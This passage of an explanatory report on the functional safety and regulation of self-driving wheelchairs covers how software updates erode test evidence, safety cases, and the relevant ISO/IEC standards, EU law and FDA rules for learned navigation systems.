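A software update can make much of the earlier test evidence irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. To be as confident in the new version as in the old one, the manufacturer would have to run it for a long time without failure or have other strong evidence that the change did no harm.

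If Envoy's airport chairs received five versions of the software over the 50,000 trips, the latest may have completed only 10,000 of them, and its bound would then be 3 in 10,000. With monthly updates and 120 passengers a day, each version would complete about 3,600 trips, so the bound would never fall below about 8 in 10,000, however many years the service ran.

Restarting testing from zero after a change would be too pessimistic if the change is small and well separated from the rest of the system. Correcting the spelling of a destination on the screen, for example, does not change the brakes. But retraining a neural network can alter every trained value at once. New examples of dark staircases may help the network recognise stairs but also make it stop at dark carpets or miss something it used to recognise.

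A separate monitor limits the loss of evidence, because a proof of the monitor remains valid as long as the new controller stays within the limits the proof assumes. The manufacturer can also replay old sensor recordings, especially of near misses, and install the update on a few supervised chairs first. Replay is less informative once the new version steers differently, because the recorded readings no longer match where the chair would be.

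Surroundings change too. If an airport replaces a wall with a glass partition, the old trips no longer represent the new ones, even though the software is the same. Operators should record the software version and route for every trip so they can tell which records still apply.

### Making the case for a particular chair

Because no single kind of evidence is enough, manufacturers of critical systems often write a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as that an airport chair will drive down a staircase less than once in ten million hours. The manufacturer then breaks the claim into parts that somebody can check:

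| Part of the claim | Possible evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The route stays away from stairs | Map and site inspection | The chair misjudges its position |
| The floor sensor detects a drop in time | Tests on each type of floor and in each kind of light | The airport lays a new floor |
| The monitor always requests braking early enough | Mathematical proof | The brakes are weaker than assumed |
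| The brakes stop the loaded chair | Measured stopping distances | Worn brake linings |
| One fault can't disable both the map and the floor sensor | Wiring analysis and tests with deliberate faults | A shared computer or power supply |

The last column contains information that a count of successful trips leaves out. A million trips may include none in which the chair lost track of its position near a staircase, so they may not show whether the floor sensor would have saved the passenger. A safety case has to cover that situation explicitly, and a test team can create it with an empty chair. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing systems for this kind of analysis from the beginning, with few interacting parts and simple relations between their failures.

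Doubts about the argument itself can matter more than the failure rates in it. Suppose a manufacturer calculates 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour and is 99 percent sure that the reasoning is sound. If it is wrong, perhaps because a floor polish confuses the sensor, the chair fails once in 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is about 100 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. Another million hours on familiar floors would barely reduce that doubt, but an afternoon of tests on polished floors might reduce it.

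Some experienced engineers reject such probabilities for design faults because they think people use the numbers to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini disagree in their 2011 article, arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a weak result is useful if it shows that a system should not yet go into service. The critics have a point about invented precision, since nobody can measure whether the doubt is 1 percent or 3 percent, but engineers can still use the calculation to decide where to test next.

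A safety case can also mislead if its writers look only for evidence that supports the claim. The manufacturer wants to sell the chair, so somebody else should look for gaps, for example by asking which single observation would prove the claim wrong. The operator then needs to watch for that observation in daily service. If the map is supposed to keep the chair 20 metres from any stairs, one recorded approach to within 10 metres is enough reason to stop the service and investigate, even after 50,000 trips without an injury.

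## What do standards and law require?

Each country's law determines whether anyone outside the company checks the safety case before a wheelchair goes on sale there. Standards are usually voluntary, but they describe tests that authorities accept as evidence. In the European Union, the European Commission lists harmonised standards for particular laws. A product that meets one of these standards counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

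European and American law classify a product mainly by the purpose its manufacturer gives it. Two chairs may have the same motors, sensors and software, including a learned navigation system that chooses the route and speed, but different rules can apply if one is prescribed to a rider and the other carries passengers through an airport.

### What the wheelchair standard tests

ISO 7176 is a series of wheelchair standards on matters such as stability, brakes and speed. ISO (2022) published the current edition of part 14, on power and control systems, in March 2022. That part covers chairs and scooters that carry one disabled person at up to 15 kilometres per hour.

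Part 14 has a chapter on single faults, meaning one defective safeguard or one abnormal condition at a time. Testers check what the chair does when the controller processes the command signal incorrectly, when an output device fails, and when the power fails. A shorted transistor that keeps feeding a motor would be an output failure. Testers normally use the 6-degree slope because changes in the chair's behaviour are easier to see there than on a level floor. They measure stopping distances to within 10 centimetres.

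These tests suit a chair that a person steers. ISO defines the control device as the part the operator uses to indicate speed and direction, and the controller as the part that converts this input into motor power. On the self-driving chair, a neural network chooses the speed and direction. The tests can show whether the chair stops when the network's signal disappears, but not whether the network will steer it down a staircase while the signal is intact. No section heading in part 14 mentions autonomous navigation or machine learning.

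Part 14 has a section on software faults, and it refers to two broader medical standards. IEC 62304 describes how to plan, test and maintain medical software, but sets no maximum error rate for a neural network. ISO 14971, on risk management, requires the manufacturer to consider hazards in normal use as well as after faults, so the analysis should include the chance that the wheelchair misreads a staircase. The manufacturer itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

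### A robot standard that is dropping passengers

ISO 13482 has been the closest standard for an airport chair that its manufacturer sells as a transport robot. The standard covered "person carrier" robots, with a speed limit of 20 kilometres per hour, but excluded medical devices (ISO, 2014), so a prescribed wheelchair falls outside it.

ISO (2024) deleted the clauses on person carriers from the draft revision, which now contains no requirements for transporting people. In June 2026, the revision was a final draft awaiting approval, and ISO lists it as the replacement for the 2014 edition. A planned standard for safety requirements common to industrial and service robots also excludes transporting or lifting people.

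This is unfortunate, because much of the draft would be useful for an airport chair. It has sections on wrong autonomous decisions, navigation, braking, and restarting after a stop. It sets the required reliability of each safety function much as the machinery chart does. The draft also warns that standard figures for how fast people approach a machine may not fit older people and children. An airport chair's manufacturer can still apply these sections voluntarily and test the brakes to ISO 7176, but it would have to make its own case for combining them.

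### A safe stop for robots that fall over

Most stop requirements are written for machines that stay where they are when they lose power. A balancing robot falls, so an ISO committee is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels.

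The project proposal explains why existing standards were not enough. According to ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. In June 2026, the new standard was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment.

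To define a safe stop for such a robot, the committee has to specify a posture, such as kneeling, that the robot reaches before the power goes off, as well as whether the motors have power. It also has to specify a power reserve or a safety distance in case the power fails before the robot reaches that posture.

The draft would not apply to a wheelchair that balances on two wheels, because it excludes robots that people ride and places open to the public. Its definition of a stop could still help wheelchair designers, though a wheelchair, unlike a kneeling robot, has a passenger whom the movement might throw out of the seat.

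### Neural networks in safety functions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions and the source of the SIL grades. The designer specifies a safe state, which the system must reach or maintain after detecting a dangerous fault. The standard does not prescribe a particular kind of stop.

To address single faults, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, limits the safety integrity level (SIL) that a design without a backup channel can reach. If 95 percent of a microcontroller's failures either stop the wheelchair by themselves or trigger a detection circuit, a stop function that depends on this microcontroller alone can reach at most SIL 2 under the standard's usual method. Adding a second channel that can also stop the chair raises the limit to SIL 3. These limits, like the hourly failure rates, apply only to hardware.

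IEC 61508 lists recommended techniques for each SIL to guard against design faults. The 2010 edition recommends against one entry in the software tables, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", at SIL 2 and above. This entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, though engineers often treat it as a ban on neural networks. A designer may still use such a technique if the assessor accepts the reasons. Tracing requirements is a larger obstacle. The standard calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement to a part of the program and check that part, but no single part of a neural network corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a descending staircase".

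ISO/IEC (2024) published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small network with three inputs might be in class I if engineers can check its output over the whole input range, whereas a large network that reads camera images would be in class II at best.

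TR 5469 also distinguishes levels of use according to the network's role. On the example chair, a network that triggers the brakes when it detects a staircase is part of a safety function. A network that only plans the route is outside that function if a separate monitor can stop the chair, but it can still affect safety indirectly.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. They registered the first part, which contains the requirements, as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance on the same three uses of AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The third contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

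The draft scope of the third edition of IEC 61508, which BSI posted for comment, covers class I software, and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It has no equivalent provision for class III. IEC describes the AI changes in part 1 as a clarification of the scope that adds few requirements and refers to outside guidance. On 29 May 2026, IEC registered the final text of part 2 for approval.

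In mid-2026, a manufacturer that wanted to use a learned staircase detector as its safety function therefore had several drafts and a report that set no requirements to work from. A manufacturer that used a conventional distance sensor and a simple monitor could follow the 2010 edition as it stood. This gives designers a practical reason, as well as technical ones, to keep the neural network outside the safety function.

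### Harm without a fault

The car industry's standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning cases in which every part works but the vehicle still does something dangerous. These hazards arise because a function's specification or performance is inadequate, or because people misuse the function in a foreseeable way. The Cruise taxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it is an example of inadequate specification or performance.

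ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers first try to make known hazardous situations safe, for example by restricting where the vehicle may drive. They then search for unknown ones with simulations, road tests and unusual combinations of conditions. They aim to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

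For the wheelchair, a glass door might be a known hazardous situation. A polished floor that reflects the ceiling lights and causes false readings from the drop-off sensor might be unknown until a test team finds it. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but a wheelchair manufacturer can use the same method in the risk analysis that ISO 14971 requires. This would add a systematic search for problems that the fault tests in ISO 7176 do not cover.

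### Which European law applies to the chair?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers products whose intended purpose includes compensating for a disability. A prescribed wheelchair is therefore a medical device. Powered wheelchairs normally belong to class I, the lowest risk class. The manufacturer must prepare technical documents and analyse the risks, but it declares compliance itself. Higher classes require a check by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

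A wheelchair can be both a medical device and a machine, so it must also meet any safety requirements in machinery law that are more specific than those in the device rules. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under it, a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a stop command must take priority over a start command. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within its defined task and space.

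Machinery law is the main law for an airport chair sold as a transport machine rather than a medical device. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment if a component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the chair leaves the factory. A manufacturer that reads the term narrowly could avoid the assessment, even though such a network can miss a staircase just as easily as one that keeps learning.

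The AI Act adds a third set of rules. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), confirms that the change is in force.

AI in a product is high-risk under these rules only if the product requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a wheelchair's navigation system a convenience if a failure could send the rider down a staircase. The manufacturer might argue that a separate monitor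 would stop the chair in time, but the definition leaves open whether such safeguards count.

The prescribed chair is a class I device and needs no outside assessment, so under the second condition its navigation system would normally not be high-risk, however much the rider depends on it. This could change if the manufacturer added a function that put the chair in a higher class, such as monitoring the rider's breathing.

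The high-risk duties would then apply from August 2028. They cover risk management, training data, records and accuracy, and they require that a person can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt. They do not set a maximum stopping distance or a limit on how many staircases the system may fail to detect, so those figures would have to come from standards or the manufacturer.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit of a chair model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This saves manufacturers from having to reassess old products, but it could also discourage useful updates. A company that retrained its network to recognise dark staircases might have to bring the whole system into compliance, which it could avoid by leaving the fault unfixed.

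The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for machines and requires the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that these additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and that manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, says that in principle a manufacturer will not have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another.

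| | Prescribed chair | Airport chair sold as a transport machine |
|---|---|---|
| Main EU law | Medical Device Regulation, since May 2021 | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 |
| Outside assessment before sale | Normally none | Required if a "self-evolving" learned component performs a safety function |
| High-risk AI duties | Normally none; from 2 August 2028 if the chair needs an outside assessment | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |

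The same learned staircase detector could therefore need an outside assessment on the airport chair but not on the prescribed one, even though the prescribed chair's rider may be less able to intervene. The airport chair carries more people, which is a reason for caution, but it also runs on a mapped route with staff nearby.

### Approval and updates in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts powered wheelchairs in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Before selling a new model, the manufacturer normally has to show the agency that the model is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Someone outside the company therefore examines a prescribed chair before it goes on sale, which normally does not happen in the EU.

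Comparison with an earlier device works well for a chair with a new motor. It is harder for a chair that chooses its own route, because earlier joystick-controlled powered wheelchairs don't raise the question of what a neural network will do at the top of a staircase. If the new technology raises different safety questions, the manufacturer can't rely on the comparison and must use a more demanding regulatory process. For low- and moderate-risk devices, this usually means asking the regulator to create a new device category with its own safety requirements.

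The FDA has a separate category for stair-climbing wheelchairs, which includes the balancing iBOT. In 2014 it moved them from class III, the highest-risk class, to class II, and required tests of stability, software and the ability to climb and descend safely. This shows that regulators can write specific tests for an unusual chair and then make approval easier.

Updates are a particular problem for learned software. A change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which would be slow if the manufacturer retrained its network every month. Congress therefore allowed the FDA in 2022 to approve planned changes in advance, and the agency published its final guidance for AI plans in December 2024. A plan describes the changes, explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks.

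For the example chair, the manufacturer could propose retraining the staircase detector with images from new buildings. The plan might require the new version to stop the chair in each of 1,000 staged approaches to a staircase, to make no more false stops than the old version, and to run on ten supervised chairs for a month. If an update passed, the manufacturer could install it without another submission. Letting an indoor chair drive on roads would probably go beyond such a plan, because it changes the intended use.

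This seems better than treating every update as a new product or ignoring updates. It still depends on the quality of the tests, which should include approaches in the dark as well as in daylight.

An airport chair may fall outside the FDA's device rules if its manufacturer intends it as general transport for tired travellers. If the manufacturer promotes it as a mobility aid for disabled people, the rules for powered wheelchairs are likely to apply. The self-driving chairs in Miami and Los Angeles carry only passengers who can walk, but many of those passengers ask for a wheelchair because of a disability, so the boundary between the two uses is unclear. US air travel rules require airlines to help disabled passengers through the terminal, whatever the chair's status.

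### Too many rules or too little examination?

Medical device companies argue that the AI Act repeats checks they already undergo. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry association MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI software that helps detect cancer. The manufacturer already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so the association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful check for patients. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) also calls it unfortunate that medical devices did not get the same relief as machinery.

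The European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the medical device rules, but MedTech Europe reports that the member states, which preferred parallel rules, prevailed. The dispute continues in the revision of the device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices.

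The European Union justifies keeping AI requirements by arguing that product laws do not address unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and other risks specific to AI. The wheelchair supports this argument because a class I wheelchair does not normally go through an outside assessment under the device rules, so the AI Act has no check to duplicate. The AI Act's high-risk duties normally don't apply to it either. The industry's example of duplication works because cancer software normally does go through an outside assessment.

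Stricter rules could still keep useful chairs from people who need them. A small wheelchair company may not be able to afford several projects like SAMS, which took about 30 person-months for the braking zones alone. The 2026 amendment offers smaller companies simpler documentation but does not make the tests cheaper. If a chair is delayed by two years, a care home resident who is not allowed an ordinary powered chair has to keep relying on other people to push them during that time.

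Regulators could reduce this conflict by examining the stop function more closely than the route planner. If a separate monitor reliably keeps the chair away from stairs and people, a poor route mostly just delays the rider.

ISO could add a test to the wheelchair standard without waiting for agreement on how to assess neural networks. A tester would put a dummy in the chair, have the navigation computer command the chair forward towards a mock staircase, and check whether it stops before the edge. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the protection fails in no more than about 1 percent of such approaches. At two minutes each, the runs would take ten hours. The tester should vary the floor, the lighting and the angle of approach.
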